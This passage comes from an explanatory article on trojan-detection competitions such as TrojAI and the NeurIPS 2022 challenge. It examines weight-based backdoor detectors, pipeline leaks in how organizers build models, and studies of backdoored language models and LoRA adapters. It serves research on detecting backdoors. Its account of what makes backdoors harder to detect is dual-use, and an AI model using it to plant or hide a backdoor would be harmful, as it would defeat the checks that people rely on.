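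The method compares activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations over the first few words. They translated this difference into related words, and also added it to the model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. For the cake model, the words included "Culinary", and a request for a joke produced text about baking.

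An AI agent that had the activation results and could ask the models five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activation results did so for 39%.

The traces seem to come from overfitting to whatever all the fine-tuning examples have in common. When Minder and colleagues removed the difference from a model's activations, the model predicted its fine-tuning data less well. Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces, even at one unrelated example for every ten, although some models then learned the intended false facts less well. Broad fine-tuning, the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace. The researchers therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models that acquire a behaviour during ordinary training, and recommend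 mixing in as much unrelated data as possible.

The warning applies to trojan competitions to the extent that their organizers also make models to order. TrojAI's "mercury laboratory thermometer" trigger looks like an example of the same problem. But Minder and colleagues read activations, which requires running the model, so their results don't establish that the traces are visible in weight statistics. They also had no matched clean group. In a competition, the clean language models have usually been fine-tuned too, and would carry traces of their own. Traces would help a detector only if they differed between clean and poisoned models, for instance because the poisoned data was more repetitive. Where poisoned examples are a small share of the training data, the clean examples may dilute the trace, much as unrelated text did.

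### From a readable setting to a leak

A detector gains more from a setting that is easier to read from the weights and that the organizers distributed more unevenly between trojaned and clean models. Suppose again that 60% of trojaned models and 40% of clean ones have a high learning rate, and that a detector reads the rate correctly for a share r of models, with errors equally likely in either direction. If it labels every model that appears to have a high rate as trojaned and the rest as clean, its accuracy is 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r). That is 60% when r = 1, 58% when r = 0.9, and 54% when r = 0.7. If half the models in each group have a high rate, the accuracy is 50% for any r.

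If the learning rate affects a layer's norm and the norm differs between clean and trojaned models, a detector trained on those labels can learn to use the norm without estimating the learning rate. The experiments on small networks make this plausible wherever training settings differ between the two groups. Establishing whether they differed in TrojAI or the NeurIPS challenge would require the organizers' records, because experiments on other networks can't show how those models were trained.

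## Why do simple classifiers on raw weights score so well?

A very simple classifier can separate clean from trojaned competition models using only their weights, so the weights must differ, whatever the cause. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) treated each weight as a coordinate, which makes a whole model a point in a space with millions of dimensions. They then looked for a flat boundary with the clean models on one side and the trojaned ones on the other. In most of the TrojAI rounds they tried, such a boundary separated the two groups almost completely.

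### The linear weight classifier

The method needs labelled models that share an architecture, so that a given position in the list of weights means the same thing in each. A model stores its weights in tensors, which are blocks of numbers such as one layer's weight matrix. Huster and colleagues leave out any tensor whose size varies between models, such as the last layer when the number of classes differs. This also removes the easiest way to read the number of classes. They string the remaining M tensors of model i together into one long vector:

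xᵢ = flatten(Tᵢ₁, Tᵢ₂, …, Tᵢ_M)

Logistic regression gives each weight a coefficient, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the model is trojaned:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·x + b))

Training fits the coefficients a and the constant b by minimizing cross-entropy on the labelled models. Fitting a coefficient for every weight is impractical, because a model may have hundreds of millions of weights and there are only about a hundred labelled models. The method therefore discards nearly all of the weights.

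The method first trains a separate logistic regression on each tensor to detect trojans, then keeps the 25 tensors with the highest average AUC on held-out training models. Without this step, an embedding matrix with 20 million weights could crowd out a normalization layer with 64, even if the smaller layer were more informative.

The next step ranks the individual weights in those tensors. If AUCₖ is the AUC of a detector that sees only weight k, the weight's rank depends on

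σₖ = |AUCₖ − 0.5|

and the 1,000 weights with the largest σₖ stay in. A weight with an AUC of 0.2 is as useful as one with 0.8, since the regression can give it a negative coefficient.

Huster and colleagues also subtract the reference model from each fine-tuned model, which leaves only the change that fine-tuning made, and then divide each tensor by its standard deviation. Subtracting first can help because the division then rescales each model's change separately. Subtraction alone can't make the groups easier to separate, because it moves every point by the same amount. Suppose a reference tensor is (1.0, −2.0, 0.5) and the fine-tuned version is (1.1, −2.0, 0.4). The change is (0.1, 0, −0.1), and dividing by its standard deviation of 0.082 gives (1.22, 0, −1.22). A model that moved twice as far in the same direction would end up with the same three numbers, so the classifier receives the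 direction of the change but not its size.

Choosing the best 1,000 weights out of millions will always turn up some that look informative. Round 11 had about 96 training models per architecture. With 48 clean and 48 trojaned models, the AUC of a weight unrelated to the label varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Among 10 million such independent weights, the best 1,000 would all have an AUC above about 0.73 or below 0.27 by chance, but would be useless for classifying new models. A high score on hidden test models therefore means that the classifier found differences between clean and trojaned models that are present in both the training and test sets.

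### Leaderboard results

Huster and colleagues submitted the same method to every round, while most rival teams tailored their detectors to each one. These are the AUC scores on TrojAI's hidden test models:

| Round | Task | Training models per architecture | Base detector | No reference subtraction | With sorting | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 72 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
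| 11 | Image classification | 96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 119 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 40 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 111 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The detector did little better than chance in Round 13, where the test models came from a different distribution than the training models. In Round 16 it ranked the models fairly well, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, no better than predicting a probability of 0.5 for every model.

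Subtracting the reference model raised the AUC in Rounds 10, 11 and 15. It made no difference in Rounds 14 and 16, where the organizers had trained the models from random starting weights and there was no reference model to subtract.

Round 9 was harder. Its 210 training models were split across three language tasks and three architectures, so each of the nine classifiers had only about 23 to learn from, and many classifiers did poorly. NIST had released the labels of the test and holdout models by then, so Huster and colleagues added the test models to the training set, quadrupling its size, and evaluated on the holdout models. Every classifier then reached an AUC of at least 0.6, but the average was only 0.77.

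### Sorting the weights

Comparing weights position by position fails for models trained from random starting weights, because the order of their neurons is arbitrary. Huster and colleagues solved this by sorting each tensor's weights from smallest to largest. The tensors (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.2, 0.3). Position k now holds the k-th smallest weight in the tensor, so the sorted list is effectively a very fine set of percentiles. Sorting also removes the information about which neurons a weight connects.

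Sorting also lets a linear classifier detect a difference in spread. Suppose the weights in one layer are more spread out around zero in trojaned models. In an unsorted tensor, each weight is as likely to be unusually low as unusually high, so its AUC is still 0.5. In a sorted tensor, trojaned models have more negative values in the first positions and larger values in the last, and a linear classifier can easily use both differences.

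On the networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which were trained from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten digits (MNIST), from 0.44 to 0.90 for German traffic signs (GTSRB), and from 0.71 to 1.00 for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). Huster and colleagues repeatedly held out 10% of the 250 training networks for each task and averaged the results, because the organizers never released the labels of the test networks. These averages are therefore not strictly comparable with leaderboard scores, which were measured on the hidden test set.

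Some results don't fit the explanation that random initialization makes sorting necessary. Without sorting, the detector reached 1.00 on CIFAR-100 and also did well in Rounds 14 and 16. Huster and colleagues don't explain these cases. The weights in a whole tensor may be slightly higher on average in trojaned models, which would let the classifier add up many small differences regardless of the order of the neurons. The detector may also have relied on weights whose position has a fixed meaning, such as the output bias for a particular class or action. Either pattern could come from the trojan or from the way the organizers trained the models.

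### A feature that works for no known reason

Huster and colleagues tested whether trojaned models have larger weights than clean ones, as they might if they must react strongly to a small trigger. For each ResNet image classifier in Round 11, they computed the norm of every weight tensor and averaged the norms. The averages for clean and trojaned models overlapped so much that a detector based on them was right 50% of the time. They found a similar overlap in most other rounds.

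They then gave the separate norms of all the tensors to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It classified 64% of held-out models correctly. Separate norms can differ between clean and trojaned models even when their average does not. For example, if two layers have norms of 10 and 10 in clean models but 11 and 9 in trojaned ones, the average is 10 in both groups, but either layer's norm separates the groups perfectly.

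Huster and colleagues conclude that the norms contain information about poisoning, but admit they have no strong justification for why. Embedding a trojan might strengthen some layers and weaken others. A difference in learning rate, weight decay or training length could do the same, since layers respond differently to these settings. The effect is also modest, at 64% accuracy. The paper doesn't report how many models were held out, but with 100 of them the standard error would be 5 percentage points, and the result would be a little under three standard errors above chance.

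Norms can't explain the linear classifier's AUC of 0.99 in the same round, because dividing each tensor by its standard deviation removes nearly all information about its size. This argues against the crudest shortcut, in which trojaned models trained for longer and so moved further from the reference model. But training settings affect the direction of the change too. Weight decay shrinks every weight towards zero, so the change in a fine-tuned tensor is roughly

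T − T_ref ≈ −c·T_ref + (what the model learned)

where c grows with the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of steps. If c differed between the two groups, shrinkage would typically make up a different share of the change in each, and rescaling doesn't alter that share. Whether Round 11 had any such difference is unknown.

### Other detectors based on weight statistics

A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) used summaries of the weights instead of the weights themselves. Reese and colleagues describe a pipeline that adds skewness, several norms, the rank and the largest singular values to the usual layer statistics, sometimes computes these statistics for each channel within a layer, and passes them to a standard classifier, such as a random forest.

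The pipeline reached an AUC of 0.99 in Round 12, on networks that detect malicious PDF files, and between 0.95 and 0.99 in Rounds 14 to 17. In Round 18, on networks that detect malicious internet traffic, it scored only 0.72. Its cross-entropy there was 0.97, which suggests that it made confident mistakes.

Another team, from the research institute SRI, did less well with cruder summaries. It described each layer by histograms of its weights and singular values, and treated the layers as interchangeable. Reese and colleagues report that this approach had an AUC of 0.67 in Round 12 and 0.68 in Round 11, where the linear classifier reached 0.99. When SRI replaced the histograms with features learned from the raw weights, the Round 12 score rose to 0.80. The difference between clean and trojaned models in these two rounds was therefore too subtle for some summaries to capture well. The most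 successful detectors kept track of which layer each number came from.

### The case that poisoning moves the weights

A trojan has to be somewhere in the weights, and for some trojans there is a good account of where. A team from the University of California, San Diego, studied triggers that send any input to one target class. The last layer of a classifier computes the score for class c by multiplying a list of features h by a row of weights w_c. In most common architectures, the features can't be negative. For the target class to score highest on every triggered input, whatever else the image shows, its row must respond to a much wider range of features than the other rows. The sum of its weights therefore tends to be unusually large.

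The team tests for this with Dixon's Q, which divides the gap between the largest value and its nearest neighbour by the full range. If the row sums for five classes are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 4.0, then Q = (4.0 − 2.3) / (4.0 − 2.0) = 0.85, and the fifth class looks suspicious. The test compares classes within one model, so it can work without labelled examples of trojaned models, although Reese and colleagues say such examples help to set the threshold.

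Language models provide more direct evidence. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) computed a statistic from the weights of fine-tuned models without running the models or using a labelled population. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the word fragment ranked highest in the whole vocabulary was part of the trigger, which a difference in learning rate could not explain.

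Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, found that the trace in the weights is stronger when more of the training data is poisoned. They examined LoRA adapters, small files containing a LoRA update that people can share without the large model it modifies. Their trojans made the model output a word like "HACKED". They translated the strongest direction of one weight update into a ranked list of 20 words and looked for the attacker's word. It never appeared for clean adapters, and they recorded its absence as rank 21. For trojaned adapters, the average rank was 20.35 when 1% of the training data was poisoned, 9.59 at 3% and 4.75 at 5%.

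A logistic regression on 20 weight statistics per adapter classified all 100 test adapters correctly for each of three model families. As in Round 11, norms were of little use. The norm alone had an average AUC of 0.57 to 0.61, while the best statistic for one family reached 0.98. The classifier also detected every adapter with 1% poisoning, where the attacker's word was almost never visible. It must have used some other cue there, which the experiment doesn't identify. One possibility is a difference in the ordinary training data, since the benchmark's description lists eight source datasets for the clean adapters but gives only the triggers and poisoning rates for the trojaned ones.

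Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, built a backdoor detector without training on trojaned models. They taught a language model to answer questions about the weights of tiny networks (about 2,000 parameters), some with deliberate but harmless faults, and then used its answers to look for backdoors. The detector's AUC was between 0.74 and 0.89 on four kinds of backdoor, including one designed to keep hand-made statistics normal. The total norm of the weights was close to useless on all four. Because the detector wasn't trained on trojaned models, it could not have memorized the difference between labelled groups of clean and trojaned ones. Kabra and colleagues still caution that it responds to statistical correlates of backdoors and not to the mechanism itself, so by-products of poisoning may explain part of its success.

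The strongest evidence of this kind in TrojAI comes from Round 12, where all the PDF models shared a learning rate and training length. Neither setting can therefore explain the ICSI team's score of 0.99. The networks did vary in depth and activation function, so other differences could still explain it.

### Spare capacity

If poisoning does move the weights, the size of a network should affect how visible the change is. Reese and colleagues argue that a network that needs all its parameters for its main task has no spare capacity for a trojan, so inserting one disturbs weights that matter. A network with many more parameters than it needs can spread the trojan over many tiny changes, which can't be distinguished from ordinary variation. This would explain why weight analysis worked well on the small networks of Round 12, which had two to seven layers, and much worse on the 18- and 34-layer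 ResNets of Round 18.

The ICSI team tested the idea by increasing model size while keeping the dataset and trigger type fixed, and detection became less accurate. Huster and colleagues found something similar in Round 9 on question answering, the hardest of the three tasks for their detector. The detector did better on two less complex architectures, Electra and DistilBERT, than on RoBERTa. They suggest that developers could make tampering more conspicuous by not giving models much more capacity than their tasks require.

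The evidence is suggestive at best. Reese and colleagues warn that larger models yield more features, so the classifier needs more training examples to avoid overfitting. They also warn that different architectures are not strictly comparable. Both problems would make detection harder even if the trojan were equally visible in every model. Rounds 12 and 18 also differ in their data and triggers. The trigger-inversion score that Reese and colleagues list for Round 18 is 0.71, about the same as the ICSI team's, so the round may have been difficult for every method.

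Model size also matters less when a detector can isolate the change in weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues perfectly classified adapters for models with two to three billion parameters, far larger than any ResNet. Like a trojan, a shortcut cue would be harder to detect as the number of irrelevant weights grows and easier to detect once the reference model's weights are removed.

### The case that the classifier learns the organizers' habits

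The linear classifier ranks weights by how well they predict the organizers' label and keeps the best predictors, whether or not they reflect the trojan itself.

The features that work best for detecting trojans also reveal how a network was trained. Unterthiner and colleagues predicted networks' accuracy almost perfectly from percentiles of their weights, and Eilertsen and colleagues used percentiles to recover the optimizer. A sorted weight tensor is a finer version of those percentiles. Sorting helped a lot in the 2022 challenge, where the trojaned networks had gone through a second stage of training that the clean ones had not. Subtracting the reference model exposes the effects of the training settings as well as the poisoned data.

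The failed prediction about norms also supports this view. Huster and colleagues had a reason to expect larger weights in trojaned models, but it turned out to be wrong, and the features that did work had no such reason behind them. Round 9 is also consistent with this view. In that round, the organizers put trigger phrases into the training text of some clean models, which removed one difference between the groups, and the linear classifier had its lowest average apart from Round 13. But each classifier there had few models to learn from at first, and the tasks were harder, so the decoy phrases may have had little effect on that average.

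Work on adapters shows that a weight-based detector can depend closely on how its training examples were made. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, trained a logistic regression on singular-value statistics from a large public library of clean and trojaned adapters. Its AUC was 0.9986 on new adapters of the kinds it was trained on, but averaged 0.87 when it was trained on one attack and tested on another. A detector trained on other LoRA variants had an AUC of only 0.26 on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that divides its capacity among the weight matrices during training. This means it usually ranked clean AdaLoRA adapters as more suspicious than trojaned ones.

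Pitzalis and colleagues also tried the approach of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues on this library, and its average AUC on unseen attacks was 0.48. They used five statistics instead of 20, so this is not an exact replication. Failure to transfer also doesn't prove that a detector relied on shortcuts, because a real trojan may leave a different trace when the attack or the training method changes. A detector can also transfer while relying on shortcuts. The linear classifier still worked when Huster and colleagues swapped one trigger for another in clothing classifiers they had trained themselves, but it may have relied on an artifact common to both sets of trojaned models.

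It is therefore only an inference that the linear classifier exploited pipeline leaks in the competition models. Huster and colleagues did not compare the training settings of clean and trojaned models or report any leak.

### Why the same score fits both explanations

Let s stand for the features that the trojan causes and h for those that come from the organizers' habits, and suppose that the two vary independently within each group. The best possible detector scores a model by how much likelier its weights are among trojaned models than among clean ones:

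log [p(s, h | trojaned) / p(s, h | clean)] = log [p(s | trojaned) / p(s | clean)] + log [p(h | trojaned) / p(h | clean)]

The detector adds the two terms together, and the AUC measures only how well the sum ranks the models.

If both features follow bell curves with the same spread in each group, and the group averages are d standard deviations apart, a detector's AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.99 requires d = 3.29. This difference could come entirely from the trojan, entirely from the habits, or equally from both. If they contribute equally, each has d = 2.33, since independent differences combine as √(2.33² + 2.33²) = 3.29, and either feature alone would give an AUC of 0.95.

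Suppose three detectors each score 0.99 on the leaderboard. One uses only the trojan's features, one uses only the habits of whoever trained the models, and one uses both. On models from someone whose habits are the same for clean and trojaned models, the first would still score 0.99 and the second would fall to 0.5. The third would score about 0.88, below the 0.95 it could reach with its trojan features alone, because the habits term would add only noise.

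## What have organizers done to keep the two groups of models alike?

A detector can't exploit the organizers' habits in building models if those habits are the same for clean and trojaned models. TrojAI's organizers tried to make the two groups alike in several ways, though often with another aim, such as reducing false alarms or making a round harder. They also changed the tasks and models from round to round, so the effect of any one control is rarely clear.

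### The dry run and the first round

The program began with a dry run, Round 0. According to NIST's *Challenge Round 0 (Dry Run) Test Dataset* (2020), its 200 image classifiers, half of them trojaned, were used to test the evaluation system and are not suitable for research. NIST names no specific defect, and the models had the same three architectures and the same kind of invented traffic signs as those in Round 1. But the trojaned models do seem to have been easy to detect. Reese and colleagues report that the lowest cross-entropy any submission reached on the test models was 0.160 in Round 0 and ranged from 0.247 to 0.324 across Rounds 1 to 10.

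Some researchers used Round 0 anyway. *Cassandra* (2020), which presents a trojan detector, covers both Round 0 and Round 1, and reports that the trojaned models in each were about as accurate as the clean ones. This is an outside check on the organizers' effort to make their models as accurate as they could, so that detectors would not flag ordinary errors as trojans. Equal accuracy also prevents detectors from using lower accuracy as a sign of poisoning. But the two groups may still have been trained differently. If a trojaned model needs more epochs to reach 99% accuracy, its weights may show the extra training.

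NIST ran every detector offline on its own machines and isolated each run from the others, so a detector couldn't store what it found for the team's next submission. These precautions kept detectors from looking up labelled models online and kept their designers from examining the hidden models. They couldn't remove a cue in the weights, because a detector has to read the weights to classify a model. NIST also sent each team the logs from its runs, and a detector may have been able to pass a little information about the hidden models to its designers that way.

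NIST also reran the submitted detectors on the public training models. A detector that does much better there than on the test models has probably learned incidental features of the training set. A detector that does equally well on both has learned something the two sets share, which could be the trojan or a pipeline leak.

Two of the four qualifying teams failed the Round 1 holdout set, but one submission by the team IceTorch did well on it. NIST reported a holdout cross-entropy of 0.225 for that submission, lower than the 0.303 that Reese and colleagues give as the best result on the test set. With only 100 holdout models, the margin of error was about 0.1, so the difference could be luck, but there is no sign that this detector had overfitted the test models. The holdout labels were also more reliable because, according to NIST, the bug that left some "poisoned" Round 1 models without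 a trigger did not affect the holdout set.

Later in the program, when rounds stayed open to new submissions, the organizers used the holdout set only when they saw a need. They made no holdout set for the question-answering round of August 2023 or the large-language-model rounds of 2024.

### False alarms and adversarial training

The models in Round 2 were more varied. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) lists the changes: models had 5 to 25 classes instead of always 5, triggers could be image filters as well as polygons, and triggers affected one, two or all classes instead of always all of them. The last change probably made weight analysis harder, because a model can learn a trigger that works on only one class without enlarging the target class's row of weights in the last layer as much.

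Round 2 was short. In October, Kulp-McDowall (2020) announced in *Round 3 is Now Live!* that the organizers were moving straight to the next round, partly because of concerns about false positives in Round 2's data.

A clean network can look trojaned if a small change to its inputs reliably causes errors. An attacker finds these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, after training, but inserts a trojan during training or by editing the weights later. A trigger-inversion detector finds much the same thing in both cases, a small patch that causes a wrong answer. The organizers wanted clean networks to resist such patches so that they would be easier to tell apart from trojaned ones.

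Their method was adversarial training, which chooses the weights w to solve

min over w of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_w(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input with correct answer y, f_w is the network, L is the loss, and δ is an alteration no larger than ε. The inner step searches for the alteration that raises the loss the most, and the outer step adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered input correctly. If this works, fooling a clean network takes a larger patch, while the trigger in a trojaned network still works at its original size.

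Adversarial training can reduce false alarms, but it adds settings that may differ between the two groups. Kulp-McDowall explained that the organizers varied these settings on purpose to see how they affected detection. Reese and colleagues later found that the level of adversarial training in clean models sometimes correlated with false alarms. They described any link between the poisoning and the adversarial training as unintentional. False alarms continued, and teams had to write their own filters to remove them.

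Round 3 was close to an experiment on this control, because NIST kept the rest of the design identical to Round 2. The organizers also automatically reran every detector that teams were still sharing with them. Comparing the same detectors on both sets of models would show what changed, although the networks were new. The best scores are much weaker evidence, because teams were improving their detectors between rounds. The lowest test-set cross-entropy fell only from 0.324 in Round 2 to 0.300 in Round 3.

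### Triggers that should not fire

If every training image with a red polygon is labeled "speed limit", a trojaned network may learn to treat the polygon itself as a kind of speed-limit sign and predict that label wherever the polygon appears. To prevent this, Reese and colleagues also put the trigger on images of other classes and kept the correct labels. The network then had to learn that the polygon changes a stop sign's label to "speed limit" but has no effect on a yield sign's label.

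Organizers set other conditions on triggers too. Some triggers worked only in one part of the image, and some polygon triggers only in one colour. In the sentiment models of Round 5, a trigger phrase might work in the first half of a review but not the second. NIST calls the versions that have no effect "spurious triggers".

Careless poisoning makes a trojaned model react strongly to the patch regardless of context, and spurious triggers remove this side effect. A detector that searches for one patch that forces the same answer on every image will therefore find less. But in these designs, organizers put the spurious triggers in the training data of trojaned models. Clean models were still never trained on red polygons, so a detector could look for any trace of training on them. Spurious triggers might even strengthen that trace, because they add more polygons to the data.

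The ninth round reduced this difference between clean and trojaned models by also putting trigger phrases into the training text of some clean models. A proper test of the effect would need two populations that differed only in whether the clean models had seen the phrases.

### Round 5 and the limits of a balanced design

Each TrojAI round followed an experimental design, a plan that lists which settings to vary and which values each can take. Reese and colleagues wanted these designs to show what makes a trojan hard to detect. A design can also stop a setting from predicting the label if clean and trojaned models receive each value equally often.

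TrojAI opened its fifth round on 24 February 2021 (TrojAI, 2021, *Round5 is Now Live*). NIST built the models from three language models, two types of classifier, three dropout rates (the share of units that training randomly switches off at each step), eleven collections of reviews, and either no adversarial training or one of 24 versions of it. These settings apply to clean and trojaned models alike and can be combined in 4,950 ways. With only 1,656 models in the training set, NIST could not have included both a clean and a trojaned model for most combinations. It could at best balance each setting separately, for example with 276 clean and 276 trojaned models for each language model.

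Even if organizers balance each setting separately across the two groups, a combination of settings can still reveal which models are trojaned. Suppose half the models in each group use the language model BERT and half use GPT-2, and half have low dropout and half have high. If the clean models pair BERT with low dropout and GPT-2 with high, while the trojaned models do the reverse, neither setting alone predicts the label, but the two together determine it. Random assignment makes such an extreme pattern very unlikely in a large population, although weaker versions will occur by chance.

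A design also covers only the settings that the organizers listed, which may not include the software version or the order in which they trained the models. Organizers apply the design before the release tests, which can unbalance the groups again by discarding models. However, NIST recorded each model's settings in a public metadata file, so outsiders can check how well balanced the released models are.

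In this round, NIST also tested every trigger on 100 clean models to confirm that it was neutral. A trigger word like "dreadful" would also affect clean models, and a detector might flag them. In addition, NIST left the language models unchanged and trained only a classifier on top of them, so clean and trojaned models shared most of their weights.

Sharing the language model removed one source of differences between the two groups, but it confined the trojan and every other trace of training to a classifier with at most about 3.7 million weights, compared with about 110 million in BERT. Teams also had more labelled examples than in any other round. These conditions were unusually good for weight analysis, whether it relied on the trojan or on a shortcut cue.

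A packaging mistake in Round 5 then left triggers in 158 training models, 47 test models and 38 holdout models that NIST had labelled clean. NIST suggests that researchers ignore Round 5 and use Round 6, a similar sentiment classification round from April 2021.

The mistake was large enough to distort the scores. If half of the 504 test models were labeled "clean", then 47 of those 252 models, or 19%, contained a trigger. A detector that recognized perfectly whether a model contains a trigger, but used no other information, would rank each trojaned model above the 205 truly clean ones and tie it with the 47 contaminated ones. Its AUC would therefore be 0.81 + 0.19/2, or about 0.91. Its cross-entropy would be at least 0.258, even if it assigned the best possible probability to every model.

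The best single submission in Reese and colleagues' list had a cross-entropy of 0.252, close to this limit. That may be a coincidence, since the best submissions in several other rounds had similar losses. But when they combined the teams' best detectors using decision trees, the loss fell to 0.134, lower than detectors that responded only to the presence of a trigger could achieve. The analysis may have left out the contaminated models or corrected their labels. If it did neither, the detectors' scores must have reflected some other difference between the models NIST poisoned on purpose and those it contaminated by accident.

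### Training from scratch or from a shared model

Reese and colleagues say they trained models from scratch whenever possible, while Huster and colleagues, who built the linear weight classifier, describe the vision and language models they used as fine-tuned. The two statements mostly concern different rounds. The organizers trained the early image classifiers from scratch, but by May 2021 they were fine-tuning public language models to recognize names in text. They later used public models for object detection and for every round with large language models. The linear classifier's main results come from Rounds 10 to 16, after this change, although the models in the reinforcement-learning rounds of that group started from random weights.

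The starting point matters because a detector has to find a consistent difference among random ones. As an invented example, suppose that poisoning raises one weight by 0.004 on average, and that ordinary fine-tuning from a shared starting point shifts it randomly with a standard deviation of 0.002. The two groups' means are then two standard deviations apart, and this weight alone gives an AUC of 0.92. If the organizers instead train every model from its own random start, so that the weight varies with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same increase gives an AUC of only 0.52.

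The calculation gives the same result whether the increase comes from poisoning or from a higher learning rate, so organizers who fine-tune need to match the training settings of clean and trojaned models more closely.

Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion, unlike weight analysis, worked better on models trained from scratch. The choice of starting point therefore affects which type of detector performs better. Researchers can't measure the size of this effect from TrojAI's rounds, because the tasks and architectures changed along with the starting point. They would have to build both kinds of population for the same task, with the same triggers.

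It is also debatable whether training from scratch or fine-tuning is more realistic. Reese and colleagues describe training from scratch as the more realistic problem, but one threat they considered is an attacker who downloads a public model, fine-tunes it to add a trojan and uploads it again under a similar name. A buyer who suspected this could compare the model with the original, just as an entrant can in a fine-tuned round. But the buyer would not have a set of clean models fine-tuned by the same attacker.

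### Fewer models to learn from

The organizers cut the size of the training sets sharply, though not steadily. The last column of this table gives the gap that chance alone would typically create between the two groups if the organizers tossed a coin for each model to choose between two values of a setting. For n models, about half of them trojaned, the standard deviation of this gap is about 1/√n.

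| Round | Training models | Test models | Chance gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 3 |
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 2 |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 48 | 480 | 14 |
| Three language tasks, January 2022 | 210 | 420 | 7 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 120 | 240 | 9 |
| Network traffic, March 2024 | 384 | 48 | 5 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | 29 |
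| Large language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | 30 |

The figure of 48 models for April 2021 omits a second training set of 96 that NIST published for that round. Including it brings the total to 144 and lowers the chance gap to 8 points.

A smaller training set makes it harder for a detector to learn a weak pipeline leak. The 60/40 split in learning rates from the earlier example is a 20-point gap. Among 1,000 models, that is far larger than the 3-point gap expected by chance. Among 12 models, it is smaller than the 29-point gap expected by chance, so a detector couldn't distinguish the leak from chance. Weak traces of the trojan also become harder to learn, and Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis performed worse with little training data.

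Even a small set of models can reveal a strong leak. If every trojaned model had a visibly different learning rate from every clean one, a dozen examples would be enough to learn the difference. Teams could also draw on earlier rounds, which Reese and colleagues say they used to make their detectors more general. This may have helped them learn what trojans have in common, but they could also have learned any habits that the organizers kept from one round to the next.

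In a few cases the organizers supplied just one clean and one trojaned model. Any difference between the two models separates them perfectly, so the labels aren't enough to determine which differences come from the trojan. A detector has to be based on other information about trojans.

### Fixing faults in later rounds

The organizers sometimes noticed a problem with their models and changed the next set. After the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" proved too easy to find, they stopped teaching language models a fixed response to each trigger. Instead, they used an open language model to write altered answers to many questions. In one version, the trojaned model answers a question correctly and then advertises an invented product. Reese and colleagues found that the models could write advertisements that suited the question and were not in the training data.

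This prevents a detector from finding the trojan by looking for a memorized response. But the trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, and a model might complete it too readily, as before.

The organizers also changed the data for networks that classify internet traffic as normal or malicious. The February 2024 models received the addresses of the sending and receiving computers as input, and might have learned to recognize those addresses instead of the malicious activity. For the March 2024 round, the organizers replaced the addresses with random ones. This removed the shortcut for both clean and trojaned models, but it is unclear whether it also affected trojan detection. Reese and colleagues say that only the data processing changed, but teams also had 384 training models in March instead of 48, which makes the two rounds harder to compare.

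### The 2022 challenge

The NeurIPS challenge used a simpler population of models. For the detection track, Mazeika and colleagues supplied 1,000 labelled networks, half of them trojaned, with 250 for each of four image datasets. They used one architecture per dataset: a five-layer network for handwritten digits, a Wide Residual Network for each of the two sets of small photographs, and a vision transformer for traffic signs. Within a dataset, a detector therefore could not use the architecture or the number of classes to tell trojaned networks from clean ones.

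The organizers made each trojaned network from a clean one and penalized it for differing from clean networks, so the two groups started training differently. This method is meant to make the trained networks similar, rather than to balance the training settings as TrojAI's designs were. In their account of the competition, Mazeika and colleagues don't give learning rates, batch sizes or training lengths for either group, so it is unclear whether any of these matched.

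Mazeika and colleagues tested their matching method on networks that classify handwritten digits, running three baseline detectors on ordinary trojaned networks and on matched ones. The highest AUC among the three detectors was 0.94 on the ordinary networks and 0.74 on the matched ones. The matching thus removed much of what these detectors relied on, but not everything a detector could use, since the winning team in the detection track reached an AUC of 0.9998 with a method based largely on simple statistics of each layer's weights.

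The organizers also made rules against exploiting accidental differences. The competition's website lists two examples of forbidden features: differences in Python classes, the software templates that define the networks, and a counter in batch normalization layers that records how many batches of data the layer has processed in training. If a clean network trained for 4,000 batches and a trojaned one trained for another 2,000 after that, entrants could detect the second stage of training from the counter without analyzing the weights. It's unclear from the rules whether the counters in the released networks differed in this way. But the organizers changed the rules on 25 July 2022, the same day they replaced the validation networks that had the unexplained loophole, so the two changes may be connected.

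The same rules allowed every feature derived from a network's trained parameters. Entrants could therefore infer the length of training from the weights, though they could not read it from a counter. This distinction was practical because organizers can check whether a program reads a counter, and they did inspect the winning teams' code, but they could hardly forbid a classifier to use the part of a weight's value that came from extra training.

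Two other rules may have made leaks in the weights more useful. One let entrants use statistics computed across all the hidden networks, for example to sort them into clusters. If the second stage of training had left a consistent trace, clustering might have found it without any labels. The other rule barred entrants from training their own networks from scratch, because teams with more computing power would have had an advantage. As a result, detectors could be trained only on the organizers' networks, and could not learn which features disappear when someone else does the training.

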